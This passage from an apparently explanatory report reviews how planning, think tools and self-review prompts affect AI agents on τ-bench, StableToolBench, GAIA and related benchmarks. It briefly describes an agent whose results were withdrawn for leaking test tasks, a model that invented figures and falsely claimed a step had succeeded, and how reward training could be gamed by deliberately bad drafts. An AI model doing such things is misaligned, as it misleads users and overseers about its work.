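OpenAI reports that the three reminders together raised its internal SWE-bench Verified score by "close to 20%". Separately, it reports that prompting the model to plan explicitly raised the pass rate by 4%, while passing tools through the API's tools field raised it by 2%. OpenAI gives no starting scores, sample sizes or number of runs, and it doesn't say whether the percentages are relative or in percentage points. It also gives no separate figures for the reminders to persist and to use tools instead of guessing.

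That last omission makes a large difference. If the reminders brought the agent to its best score of 55%, it started at about 35% if they added 20 percentage points, or about 46% if they raised the score by a relative 20%. Either gain is too large to be luck, but chance could account for much of the 4% gain.

If the effects add up, planning accounts for about a fifth of the total gain, and most of the gain came from getting the model to keep working and look things up. This fits OpenAI's description of the reminders as turning the model from a "chatbot-like state" into a more eager agent. But OpenAI doesn't say whether it tested planning with the other two reminders already in place, so the split is a guess.

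OpenAI also credits the model's training, which taught GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more literally than earlier models. The same wording might help much less in a model without that training. Following instructions literally can also cause errors. OpenAI warns that a rule such as "you must call a tool before responding to the user" can lead a model to invent arguments or leave them empty when the user hasn't supplied the details. It recommends adding an instruction to ask the user for the missing information.

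### τ-bench, a test without helpful error messages

An agent that repairs software can run the program to see if the repair worked. A customer-service agent often has no such test, so it depends more on its own checks. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, published the *τ-bench* tests in 2024. A language model plays a customer with a request, and the agent learns the details only by talking to this customer. The agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a database. The 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks are graded mainly on the final state of the database.

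In 2024 GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks. Its pass^8 on retail, the chance of succeeding at the same task in all eight attempts, was about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, a 61% success rate would have given a pass^8 of only 2%, so GPT-4o must have handled some requests reliably and failed at others nearly every time.

The airline tasks have serious faults. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from Princeton's agent-testing project HAL, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. In many tasks the right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on retail. Because that agent does the same thing every time, its airline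 pass^k is 38% for every k.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark with a telecom part in which the customer also has tools, so the agent must guide the customer through steps such as changing a phone's settings. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, corrected many of the older tasks and added tests of voice calls and of work with a large set of company documents. Scores on the corrected tasks are therefore not directly comparable with scores from 2024 and 2025.

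Leading models now routinely exceed 80% on the older airline, retail and telecom parts, according to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*. Claude Opus 4.6 has the top score in LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, at 99.3%. The newer banking part is much harder. Agents must search 698 documents for the rules that apply, and a task takes 9.5 tool calls on average. When Sierra released it, the best model succeeded in 25.5% of tasks, and in only about 40% even when it was given the relevant documents. By the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the best score in Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, at 51.3%.

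### A tool that only records a thought

Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (March 2025) reports tests of a tool that came with *τ-bench*. The tool takes one text argument, "thought", which the harness adds to the record when the model calls the tool. The tool fetches no information and changes nothing in the database. It serves the same purpose as a thought in ReAct, except that the model records the thought through a tool call, whenever it chooses to.

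Anthropic distinguished the tool from extended thinking, in which Claude reasoned at length before it began to respond. The tool was for pausing later, for example after a tool call had returned new information. Anthropic tested both on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the airline tasks, it also tested the tool with an addition to the system prompt.

| Set-up | Airline, pass^1 | Airline, pass^5 | Retail, pass^1 | Retail, pass^5 |
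|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.2% | 10.0% | 78.3% | 58.3% |
| Extended thinking | 41.2% | 16.0% | 77.0% | 54.8% |
| Think tool | 40.4% | 10.0% | 81.2% | 62.6% |
| Think tool and airline prompt | 58.4% | 34.0% | – | – |

The airline figures come from Anthropic's table, which shows a gain of 25 points. Its text gives 57.0% for the tool with the prompt and 37.0% for the baseline, a gain of 20 points. Anthropic doesn't explain why the two sets of figures differ.

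The added prompt tells the model to use the tool after it receives a tool result and before it acts or replies. The model should use it to list the rules that apply, check that it has all the information it needs, verify that the planned action complies with the policy, and look for errors in the tool results. The prompt includes two worked examples, a request to cancel a flight and a request to book three economy tickets with two checked bags each. In the booking example, a regular member gets one free bag per passenger and pays $150 for the three extra bags, while silver and gold members pay nothing.

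Baggage is a well-chosen example because the booking tool doesn't catch a misread allowance, so a check before the call is the only protection.

### Separating the pause from the examples

On the airline tasks, the tool alone raised single-attempt success by 7 points, and adding the prompt raised it by another 18. The prompt accounts for about 70% of the total gain, and for all of it when the agent had to succeed in all five attempts (k = 5). If each of the 50 tasks was run five times, which is consistent with the scores, Claude solved 5 tasks every time without the tool, 5 with the tool alone and 17 with the tool and the prompt. Anthropic writes that the improvements from the tool persisted up to k = 5, which is true of the prompted version and of the retail tasks but not of the tool alone on the airline tasks.

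The prompt's effect is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is about five times its standard error if there were five runs per task. The 7-point effect of the tool alone is about twice its standard error, and the 3-point gain on retail is less than twice its standard error, so both could be partly luck.

Anthropic left out two set-ups that would have made the results easier to interpret: the prompt without the tool, and extended thinking with the same prompt. The prompt's examples restate parts of the airline's policy and apply them to typical requests, which might help even if the model had no separate place to write. Without any added advice, extended thinking and the tool scored almost the same on a single attempt, so the prompted tool's large lead over extended thinking may come from the prompt.

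The do-nothing agent would pass 19 of the 50 airline tasks in every run, more than Claude did in any set-up. If the answer keys were the same, Claude without the tool made a change that the key did not allow in at least one run of at least 14 of those 19 tasks. Some of those keys may be wrong. Still, a prompt that makes the model check the rules before it acts may have helped mainly by getting it to refuse more often. Anthropic doesn't break down the results by type of request.

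Examples in a prompt can also reveal test answers. In December 2025 Princeton HAL withdrew all results for one agent from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's worked examples included tasks from the test set. Nothing indicates that Anthropic's examples included test tasks, but Anthropic calls its prompt "optimized" without saying how it optimised it or whether it held back any tasks for the final test. Developers who write such examples should measure their effect on requests they didn't use when writing them.

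Anthropic measured a smaller effect more carefully on SWE-bench. It compared 30 samples with the think tool to 144 without it and found an average improvement of 1.6%, far more than chance would explain. The reported effect size implies that scores varied by only about one point between samples, so each sample was probably a full run of the benchmark. Here too, the model got advice as well as a chance to pause, because the tool's description included a suggestion to think of several ways to fix a bug and judge which would be simplest and most effective.

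### Forced thinking on other models

Anthropic told developers that the tool had little downside for performance, because it changes nothing unless Claude decides to use it. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) instead made five models call a think tool before every step, gave them no worked examples, and ran every task three times. The table shows success rates without the tool and with forced thinking. Its third test comes from ToolSandbox, a set of tasks on a simulated phone.

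| Model | Retail | Airline | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.1% → 59.7% | 43.3% → 35.3% | 39.3% → 41.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3% → 65.5% | 44.0% → 52.0% | 46.7% → 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | 74.8% → 69.6% | 50.7% → 42.0% | 24.9% → 28.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.0% → 63.5% | 50.0% → 49.3% | 41.5% → 41.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.8% → 66.7% | 45.3% → 40.7% | 38.1% → 37.1% |

Forced thinking lowered the score in eight of the ten retail and airline comparisons. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI recommends prompting to plan before each call, lost 8 points on retail and gained 8 on airline. Its pass^2 on retail fell further, from 63.5% to 52.5%. The airline results come from only 150 runs per setup, so the smaller changes there mean little.

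Li and colleagues argue that private thinking can displace things the customer needs to hear. In one retail task, the customer wants to cancel a garden hose that is part of a larger order, but the shop can only cancel whole orders. Without the tool, GPT-4o explains this, and the customer decides to keep everything. With forced thinking, it writes a private note about the request and asks the customer to confirm the cancellation, without mentioning the limit. The customer agrees, which will cancel the other items too. The note as printed doesn't mention the limit either, so the agent may have overlooked the rule rather than withheld it.

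A second experiment gives better evidence for the argument. Li and colleagues took failed conversations, went back to the last message before the agent first changed the database, and inserted the information the customer had lacked. The agent then got its first change right more often than when they inserted extra words or the content of its private thoughts. Prompting agents to share such information with the customer also offset much of the harm from forced thinking. A planning instruction for an agent that talks to people should probably specify what to tell the user as well as what to think about. The problem hardly arises on SWE-bench, where the agent has no user to inform.

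Tests on other kinds of task also give mixed results. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) used DeepSeek V3.2 with its built-in reasoning switched off. The agent had to work out the rule behind a set of coloured grids and write a program that applies it. It solved 57.5% of 400 puzzles with two attempts at each. Removing the think tool from the program-writing stage lowered the score by 5.75 percentage points, while removing the step that sends failed results back to the model for correction lowered it by only 0.75. Moghe and Chin didn't test whether writing the same amount of ordinary text would have worked as well as using a separate tool.

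In *ToolSearcher* (2026), planning before each search for suitable tools had mixed effects on a small Qwen model, even though its developers had trained it with that step. Its Match score rose from 0.316 to 0.331, but its F1 score, which penalises both missing and unnecessary tools, fell from 0.531 to 0.496. *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?* (2026) found that a multi-stage procedure with tools improved answers to questions about events. On tasks that depended more on the quality of an argument, combining planning with search often added a lot of time without improving accuracy.

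### Anthropic's revised advice

Anthropic first recommended the think tool for long chains of tool calls, work with detailed policies and decisions in which each step builds on the last. It advised against the tool for single or parallel calls and for simple instructions. On 15 December 2025 it added a notice to the top of the article recommending extended thinking instead "in most cases", because extended thinking had improved and offered better integration and performance. The older recommendations still appear below the notice, so a developer who skips it could follow advice that Anthropic has largely withdrawn.

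Docker's *Think Tool*, a documentation page for people building agents with its software, also recommends the tool for models without built-in reasoning and calls it unnecessary for others. Neither company publishes a new comparison with the change in advice. Anthropic's notice doesn't address whether the worked examples in the airline prompt are still useful. They may be, since better reasoning doesn't give a model knowledge of how an airline applies its rules.

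With reasoning models, some of the gain came from changes to the harness rather than the prompt. PromptHub, which makes software for managing prompts, reports a test in which OpenAI let GPT-5 reuse its reasoning from earlier calls instead of starting afresh each time. GPT-5's success rate on the retail tasks rose from 73.9% to 78.2% without new instructions, a larger gain than the 3 points Claude got from the think tool on retail.

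The difference between models is even larger. On the customer-service tasks in its voice benchmark, Sierra reports text-only scores of 54% for GPT-4.1 and about 85% for three reasoning models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Those models are also newer and better in other ways, so the 31-point gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

### A private rubric for GPT-5

GPT-5 always does some reasoning before it answers, so OpenAI had less need to ask for a plan before every call. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding*, a short sheet of tips, instead suggests a block of instructions labelled "self_reflection" for building a new application from nothing. The procedure has three steps:

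1. The model thinks about what makes an excellent web app and writes a rubric, a list of five to seven categories to judge one by. It does not show this to the user.
2. It drafts a solution internally and judges the draft by the rubric.
3. If the draft doesn't earn top marks in every category, the model starts again.

OpenAI says only that such instructions "can help". It gives no scores with and without the block, no example rubrics and no figure for the extra cost.

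The method closely resembles Self-Refine, since the same model writes the draft and criticises it. The main addition is that the model sets out its criteria first, which may stop it from choosing criteria that suit a draft it has already written. The intended use, designing a new web app, is sensible because the work is mostly open-ended, and Self-Refine helped more with open-ended tasks than with maths. But the agent can't tell from a rubric whether a button works, so it also needs to open the app and try it, just as the GPT-4.1 workflow has the agent run tests.

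The rule for stopping is weak too. A lenient model will give its first draft top marks, so the block will have little effect, while a strict one may keep starting over and run up the developer's bill. The same sheet warns that firm language can backfire with GPT-5, for example by making the model gather far more context than it needs, and an order to start again unless every mark is perfect is very firm. The rubric is also part of the model's internal reasoning, so the developer can't easily confirm that the model wrote one. To find out whether the block is worth its cost, the developer would have to build the same apps with and without it and have people compare them without knowing which is which.

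## 2025 to 2026: Checks with stated criteria for plans, tool calls and answers

With GPT-5's private rubric, the model chooses the standards for judging its own work. A developer can instead write those standards into the prompt, with separate ones for plans, tool calls and answers. These checks can run before the agent acts, which matters when an action, such as a refund, is hard to undo. Reflexion, by contrast, needs a failed attempt to learn from and a task that the harness can reset.

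### A scored check for each role

*MIRROR*, from May 2025, gives each of the three modes its own prompt. A planner splits the request into subtasks and assigns a tool to each. A tool agent picks the tool and arguments for one subtask at a time. An answer agent writes the reply from the full trajectory. The same model plays all three roles, and each prompt requires it to end its output with an evaluation of its own work and a score from 1 to 10.

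| Role | Questions the model must ask about its draft |
|---|---|
| Planner | Do the subtasks cover the whole task without overlap? Does the plan respect the dependencies and constraints between them? Could any be simpler or combined? Does the plan apply the lessons of earlier failures? |
| Tool agent | Do the tool and arguments fully meet the subtask? Do they apply the lessons of failed attempts? Would any change serve the subtask's aim better? |
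| Answer agent | Does the answer cover every part of the task? Does it logically combine the main actions and results? Is it clear, concise and fluent? |

The scores control what happens next:

1. If the plan scores above a threshold, it goes to the tool agent. Otherwise the planner revises it.
2. The tool agent drafts a call for the first subtask and scores it. The harness runs the call only if the score is high enough.
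3. If the call fails, the failure and the agent's own evaluation go into a short-term memory, which the agent reads before trying again. This memory is cleared once the subtask succeeds.
4. When all the subtasks are done, the answer agent writes and scores the reply. If the score is too low, the whole trajectory goes into a long-term memory, and the planner starts a new round with that record in front of it.

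In one run, a user planning a hiking trip asked for trails in several national parks and the geolocation details of each city. The tool agent checked its first call before running it and found a wrong argument. But the planner had left out part of the request, so the answer agent gave its own reply a low score. In the second round, the planner added the missing subtask.

This is the same kind of mistake as the forgotten invoice in the earlier example, and the question about covering every part of the task is well suited to catching it. The dollar slip is harder to catch. The tool agent is instructed to use earlier results, but none of its three review questions covers whether the arguments agree with them. The answer agent also doesn't have to confirm that a tool result supports each statement. The criteria are specific to each role but still fairly general.

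### How much the checks contributed

The main test was StableToolBench, in which agents use a large collection of web services to complete 765 requests. A language model simulates the services, and GPT-4 Turbo judges whether the agent completed each request. The table shows average pass rates. Smurfs is an earlier system that also divides the work among several roles.

| Model | ReAct | Reflexion | Smurfs | MIRROR |
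|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.9% | 71.4% | 76.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 54.7% | 75.6% | 75.4% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.4% | 76.1% | 80.4% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 58.5% | 74.2% | 79.1% | 83.1% |

MIRROR outscored the other methods with every model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, gained the most, improving by 40 points over ReAct, while the other three improved by about 25. With MIRROR, all four scored within three points of one another, and GPT-4o mini, a small model, scored higher than GPT-4o. Either the method evens out differences in ability, or the benchmark and its judge make scores above 85% hard to reach. All of these models came out before 2025, so the results give no direct evidence about models trained to reason before they act.

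The lead over ReAct also overstates what the checks did, because MIRROR changes the division of labour as well. An ablation, in which the researchers remove one part at a time, separates the two for GPT-4o mini:

| Version | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Full MIRROR | 85.7% |
| No check on the plan | 82.1% |
| No check on tool calls | 81.3% |
| No check on the answer | 79.4% |
| None of the three checks | 78.7% |
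| All three checks, neither memory | 80.5% |
| No checks and no memories | 77.8% |

Without any reflection, the three-role system passed 77.8% of the tasks, more than any of the other four models passed with Reflexion. The checks and memories together added 7.9 points. With this many tasks, the difference between two versions varies by about two points by chance, so the total effect is well supported, but the ranking of the three checks is less certain.

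The checks and the memories seem to work much better together. Separately, the checks added 2.7 points and the memories 0.9, less than half of the gain from using both. This makes sense, because a low score is of limited use if the agent starts its next attempt without knowing what went wrong. The answer check may matter most because it determines whether the agent gets another attempt at the whole task. Without it, the other two checks added less than a point.

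Raising the plan's pass mark from 7 to 8 and then to 9 also raised the pass rate from 82.3% to 83.3% and then 85.7%. The scores for plans and tool calls were mostly high, so a lower mark would have let nearly everything through. Five rounds gave a higher pass rate (85.7% at 13,600 tokens per request) than three (83.4% at 12,800) or seven (82.3% at 17,200). MIRROR used fewer tokens than Smurfs but more than ReAct or Reflexion.

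A second benchmark, TravelPlanner, has 180 requests for trip plans that must satisfy both the user's stated limits, such as a budget, and common sense, such as a logical route. GPT-4o delivered a plan for 85.6% of the requests with ReAct and for all of them with MIRROR. The share of plans that met every stated limit rose from 7.8% to 13.3%, but the share that satisfied all the requirements stayed at 2.2%, or four trips. Checking a budget requires adding up the prices of every booking in the plan, and an agent can answer a general question about constraints without doing so.

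### Naming the errors to look for

MIRROR's ablation compares specific checks with no checks, so it can't show whether the criteria matter. The model might have done as well with a plain request to review its work. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, made that comparison with two versions of a review prompt. One only asked the model to look for problems. The other named six types of error:

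- **Goal**: the plan misreads what the user wants.
- **Completeness**: it leaves out a subtask or stops too early.
- **Constraints**: it breaks an explicit rule or limit.
- **Logic**: a step lacks something it depends on, or the order makes no sense.
- **Tool use**: it misunderstands a tool or gives it the wrong kind of argument.
- **Invention**: it relies on a tool, fact or result that doesn't exist.

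The experiments used two kinds of task. In the first, the model wrote a complete plan and a list of tool calls in advance, as in ReWOO. In the second, it read a partly finished trajectory and chose the next step, as a ReAct agent does. No tools ran in either case. Gemini 3 Pro judged the output, using a validated solution as a reference. Each of six open-weight models reviewed its own drafts in one condition and revised them after criticism from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another. The table averages the six models' scores.

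| Review | Complete plans correct | Next steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 71.2% |
| Own review, general request | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Own review, six error types | 44.6% | 66.2% |
| Claude's review, general request | 37.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude's review, six error types | 53.7% | 75.9% |

When models reviewed their own complete plans, the general request added 3 points and the list of six error types added 22. The weaker models did better with the list alone than when Claude, a much stronger model, criticized their plans without it.

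Part of this advantage is probably artificial, because the judge graded the plans by the same six error types that the reviewer was given. The detailed prompt for complete plans also contained practical hints, such as not clicking on an element before it appears on the screen. Huang and colleagues had found a similar problem with Self-Refine, where the review no longer helped once a requirement found only in the review prompt was moved into the first prompt. A fair test would give the model the six error types before it writes its first plan, but Sun and colleagues report no such condition.

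Self-review of next steps lowered the average score with either prompt. The list seems to have made the drop smaller, but a difference of three points is small enough to be chance. In one failure, the agent had to average several scientists' predictions about artificial intelligence. In its first draft, it correctly called a tool that turns phrases such as "5-15 years" into numbers. On review, the model decided that skipping this step would be more efficient. In its new draft, it called the next tool with figures that no earlier result contained and claimed that the extraction had already succeeded. The detailed prompt included a warning against such over-correction, but it also included an instruction to consider better alternatives, which may have encouraged the model to change sound drafts.

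Sun and colleagues argue that a review has less to add to a next step than to a complete plan, because a next step is a short decision and the model already has feedback from earlier tool calls. Starting accuracy probably matters too. The models were right about 23% of the time on complete plans and 71% on next steps, so a review of next steps had fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because InternVL3.5-30B, the weakest model on next steps, lost 17 points when it reviewed its work with the list, while Qwen3-VL-32B started 14 points higher and lost none.

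### How reliably a model can judge a plan

Sun and colleagues also tested their judge against human annotators, and the results give a rare estimate of two quantities in the break-even formula, the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f. The annotators marked 720 outputs. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with them on 92.2% when it had a reference solution and on 80.8% when it didn't. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

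| Judge | Wrong outputs flagged (d) | Right outputs flagged (f) |
|---|---|---|
| With a reference solution | 263 of 307 (86%) | 12 of 413 (3%) |
| Without one | 211 of 307 (69%) | 42 of 413 (10%) |

Like the second judge, an agent checking its own plan has no reference solution. If the model repairs flagged errors as often as it spoils flagged successes (r = h), the break-even accuracy is d / (d + f), which is 87% without the reference and 97% with it. On that assumption, even a strong judge with detailed criteria but no reference would do harm if it reviewed an agent that was already right 90% of the time. A model that tends to repeat its own misunderstandings when reviewing its work would probably do worse.

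A better score from the judge also doesn't guarantee equally better results when the agent carries out the plan. In a further experiment, three models wrote plans for 200 tasks from ToolSandbox and 200 from τ²-bench, and Gemini 3 Pro criticised them using the six types. Each model then revised its plan once and carried it out. On τ²-bench, results changed as follows:

| Model | Plans judged correct | Average reward when carried out |
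|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.62 → 0.69 |

The share of plans that the judge accepted rose by 30 to 40 points, while the reward rose by only 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. On ToolSandbox, the agents' actions came 3 to 6 points closer to the expected ones. Any one of these gains could be partly luck, but results improved in all six comparisons.

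The agent also made these gains with help from a critic that could see the expected actions or outcomes, though the critic was told not to reveal them. The experiment shows that correcting a plan's faults improves what the agent does, but not that the agent could have found those faults by itself.

### Criteria drawn from past failures

A list of criteria makes for a fairer test when it comes from other tasks and plays no part in the grading. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, built one from an agent's own record. They ran the agent three times on each of 100 questions from two sets that require several facts, and kept the 32 questions that it had got right in some runs and wrong in others. Gemini 3 Pro compared the successful and failed runs and produced 68 diagnoses. After merging similar ones and removing a type that was too narrow, Wang and colleagues had three planning errors:

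- **Insufficient constraint verification**: the plan accepts a likely answer without confirming every condition in the question. In one failed run, the agent had to name the character played in the final six Harry Potter films by an actor who was also in *Sleepy Hollow*. It chose Richard Griffiths, who wasn't in all six, instead of Michael Gambon.
- **Ineffective tool selection**: the plan persists with a tool that has already failed, such as a page reader that a website blocks.
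- **Shallow content verification**: the plan relies on search snippets without opening the pages.

The check runs after the agent writes a plan and before it acts. A separate reviewer, using the same model, receives the task, the plan, the available tools and a summary of what the agent has done so far. It must pass or fail the plan. If it fails the plan, it names at most two critical errors, quotes the evidence and explains how each error would affect the task. It then rewrites the plan, using examples of past successes and failures as a guide. If the agent gets stuck later, it can request a new plan, which goes through the same review.

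On one question, the agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a personal website that no longer existed. After 14 unsuccessful steps, it asked for a new plan and proposed to retrieve the site's banner image from an internet archive. The reviewer objected that the page reader couldn't fetch images and suggested reading the text of the archived page instead. The agent found a link there to a list of the symbols and their meanings.

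Wang and colleagues tested the method on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. The questions can involve web searches, files, images and several steps of reasoning. The agent ran on Smolagents, an open-source library, and had the same tools in every row of the table. Each figure is the percentage of the 165 questions that the agent answered correctly on a single attempt.

| Set-up | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
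|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 46.1 | 50.3 |
| With Reflexion | 49.7 | 52.7 |
| With Self-Refine | 49.7 | 50.9 |
| With PreFlect | 58.2 | 59.4 |
| PreFlect without the list of errors | 50.3 | – |
| PreFlect without new plans during the run | 51.5 | – |

PreFlect raised both models' scores by 9 to 12 points. It also raised the score of a different agent system, OWL, from 50.3% to 60.6%. The cost of running GPT-4.1 on all the questions rose 18%, from $46.31 to $54.48, which is modest for a method that adds a second reviewer.

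The row without the list is the most direct test of whether specific criteria beat a general review. Removing the list's three errors lowered the score by 7.9 points, or 13 questions. This is better evidence than the gain on complete plans in the *Agent Planning Benchmark*, because GAIA grades the final answer and the list came from other questions. But it is statistically weaker, because with 165 questions and one attempt at each, the gap is only about one and a half times its standard error.

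The list may also have helped because its examples contain facts about the agent's tools, and the agent had those tools in the test too. For example, the list mentions that the page reader fails on Wikipedia and that a different tool can open the same addresses. A developer could put these facts in the tool descriptions or repair the page reader, which would leave the reviewer fewer errors to catch. Wang and colleagues report no test of the agent with the same facts in its ordinary prompt.

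To limit false alarms, their reviewer is told to be pragmatic and ignore minor faults. With GPT-4.1, the reviewer still failed 74% of the plans, nearly all for weak constraint checking or a poor choice of tool. There is no figure for how many of those plans would have succeeded unchanged, so f remains unknown.

### Criteria for one field of work

*RSMeM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses even narrower criteria to adapt reflection to agents that analyse satellite images. The original Reflexion prompt requires a plausible reason for the failure and a high-level plan to avoid it. The *RSMeM* version lists the likely causes: a badly formatted answer, wording that expresses a refusal or a guess, trouble accessing the data, or too many steps. It also requires the reflection to be in a fixed JSON format.

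This tells the model more about the software but could also mislead the model, since none of the named causes is a mistake in the analysis. The list wouldn't help an agent that chose the wrong method and stated its answer confidently. Wu and colleagues wrote the new version so that Reflexion would be a fair baseline for their own system. Their main results and ablations don't compare the new wording with the original, so they don't show which prompt is better.

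Their own system, RSMeM, adds notes by experts on 64 kinds of analysis, and the agent retrieves the most relevant note for each question. When an attempt fails, the model reads the question, the note and a shortened trajectory, then writes a diagnosis of three to five sentences for the next round. The shortened trajectory keeps the model's reasoning and gives error messages extra room, but cuts long lists of files to the first three and last two.

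In one example, the agent confused the temperature that a satellite's sensor records with the temperature of the land surface, which requires a correction for how well the ground emits heat. It also made an invalid tool call, and the error message could reveal only that mistake. With the expert note, the reflection covered both mistakes, and the agent counted the right number of days on its next attempt.

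Results on Earth-Bench, a set of 248 questions, suggest that the knowledge mattered more than the reflecting:

| Set-up | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| One round with expert notes | 34.4% | 51.8% |
| Three rounds without notes or reflection | 39.3% | 51.8% |
| Three rounds with reflection | 39.7% | 53.4% |
| Three rounds with notes and reflection | 42.1% | 57.9% |

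Reflection without the notes led to one more correct answer than simply trying again for Qwen3-8B and four more for DeepSeek-V3.2. Assuming the gains from the notes and from the extra rounds add up, they account for all but one question of the full system's improvement on Qwen3-8B and all but six on DeepSeek-V3.2. These figures fit Wu and colleagues' argument that an agent without knowledge of the field often misdiagnoses its failures.

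So specific criteria probably work better than a general request to reflect, at least for complete plans, most likely because they give the model information it lacked, such as what counts as finished, which tools fail or what a measurement means. This is also a reason to give the model the same information before it writes its first draft, and to keep the review only if it still improves results.

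### Checks that code can perform

Some criteria are exact enough for the harness to apply. In CamAgent, code handles part of the checking instead of the model. It validates a tool call's arguments and its preconditions, which are the things that must already be true for the call to make sense. Strict modes also check arguments against a specification, but checking preconditions goes further because the code compares the call with the state of the task.

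In the invoice example, a precondition can stop the dollar slip, which meets the tool's specification:

```
before running Convert(amount, currency):
    if currency is not a permitted value:
        return an error that lists the permitted values
    if no earlier lookup returned this amount in this currency:
        return an error that lists the amounts found so far
    run the conversion
```

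The second rule rejects 120 dollars because the lookup returned 120 pounds. It does so every time, uses no tokens unless it finds a problem, and gives the model external feedback. In the formula, d is close to 100% for this one kind of error. The rule can still raise false alarms if the developer makes it too narrow. For instance, it would wrongly reject an amount that the user supplied in the request.

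Simple conditions are worth enforcing because models often overlook them. Sun and colleagues made 100 tasks impossible by removing the image each one needed, then counted how often models declined to go on. GPT-5 declined in 89 cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 16 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11. When models did go on, they typically planned to analyze the missing image. A harness can use one line of code to check whether a file is attached.

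Other gaps are harder for code to detect. In another 100 tasks, the request referred to something the model had no access to, such as an email address that the user had mentioned on the phone. GPT-5 declined or asked for the information in 40 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19. Code can check that an address has the right form, but it can't check that the user gave the agent that address unless the developer also makes the code search the conversation.

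The harness can also prevent some errors by offering fewer tools. When Sun and colleagues added irrelevant tools that looked relevant to the task, the share of GPT-5's complete plans that were correct fell from 77.3% to 55.4%. Their judge counted any use of such a tool as an error, even a harmless one, so the drop might be smaller in practice. When GPT-5 chose only one next step at a time, the share of correct choices fell by 7 points.

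RSMeM instead uses code to decide whether the model should reflect. Five rules check for a missing or malformed answer, an empty response, an option letter that doesn't exist, a refusal or sign of unfinished work, and language that suggests guessing. The rules don't require the correct answer, so a deployed agent could use them too. They prevent needless revision of most confident answers, but they also miss confident mistakes, such as when an agent mixes up two temperatures and then picks a valid option.

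Code can therefore catch only some of the faults that the model's own check is meant to catch. Of the complete plans that GPT-4o wrote in tests by Sun and colleagues, 44% broke a constraint, 36% had a logical fault, 15% misused a tool and 9% contained something invented. Code can check constraints that a developer foresaw and wrote down as rules, such as a spending limit, but detecting most of the other faults takes some understanding of the request.

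### Reflection learned in training

A prompt can tell a model what to look for, but it doesn't change how well the model finds and repairs errors. Training can change that skill. Tool-MVR, the model from the 2025 paper on meta-verification and reflection learning, learned from examples that lead from an error through a reflection to a correction. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* trains a similar process, called structured reflection, in which the model diagnoses a failed call before writing a new one. Agent-Reflex and REIN also train models to reflect.

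Reflecting on failed calls avoids the main danger of self-review, which is that the model may change a sound draft. The tool's error message shows that the call failed and gives evidence about the cause, so the model only has to learn how to repair the call. This raises the repair rate, r, and leaves successful calls alone. It doesn't help with the dollar slip, which causes no error message.

A model reviewing drafts that might be right has to learn when to leave them alone. REIN compares the draft before reflection with the answer after it. This kind of comparison can distinguish a useful review from one that merely accompanies a right answer. Suppose a training program scores each review +1 if it turns a wrong draft into a right answer, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if nothing changes. The average score is then (1 − p)dr − pfh, the change in accuracy from the break-even calculation.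 For the illustrative check that lowered a model's accuracy from 90% to 84%, the average is −0.06, so training would discourage the model from reviewing that way. A reward for the final answer alone gives a weaker signal about the review, because the reward is the same whether the model left a right draft alone or repaired a wrong one.

If only the difference were scored, however, the model could raise its score by writing a bad draft on purpose and then correcting it. To prevent this, a developer would need to reward the quality of the first draft too, or hold the draft fixed while training the review.

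Prompted and trained reflection are hard to compare fairly. On StableToolBench, two models trained on tool use, ToolLlama-2 and ToolGen, passed only about 46% of the tasks, far below GPT-3.5 Turbo with Reflexion or MIRROR. *MIRROR* presents this as a sign of the limits of such training. But the comparison uses different underlying models, and the trained ones had learned to call tools, not specifically to judge and repair their calls. A direct test would use the same model, tools and number of tokens to compare a detailed review prompt with training on the errors the prompt describes.

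## 2025 to 2026: Models that plan and check unprompted, and the case for shorter prompts

A reasoning model already thinks before it acts, so an instruction to plan or check may be redundant. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) reports an early comparison, called LaRMA, of three ordinary models and five reasoning models on the same nine tasks, first in a ReAct harness and then in a Reflexion harness.

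### Reasoning models in the older harnesses

Most tasks had about 55 items. The table shows the percentage of items that two ordinary models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and two reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on) got right with ReAct.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise that a request needs a tool | 83.6 | 83.6 | 80.0 | 78.2 |
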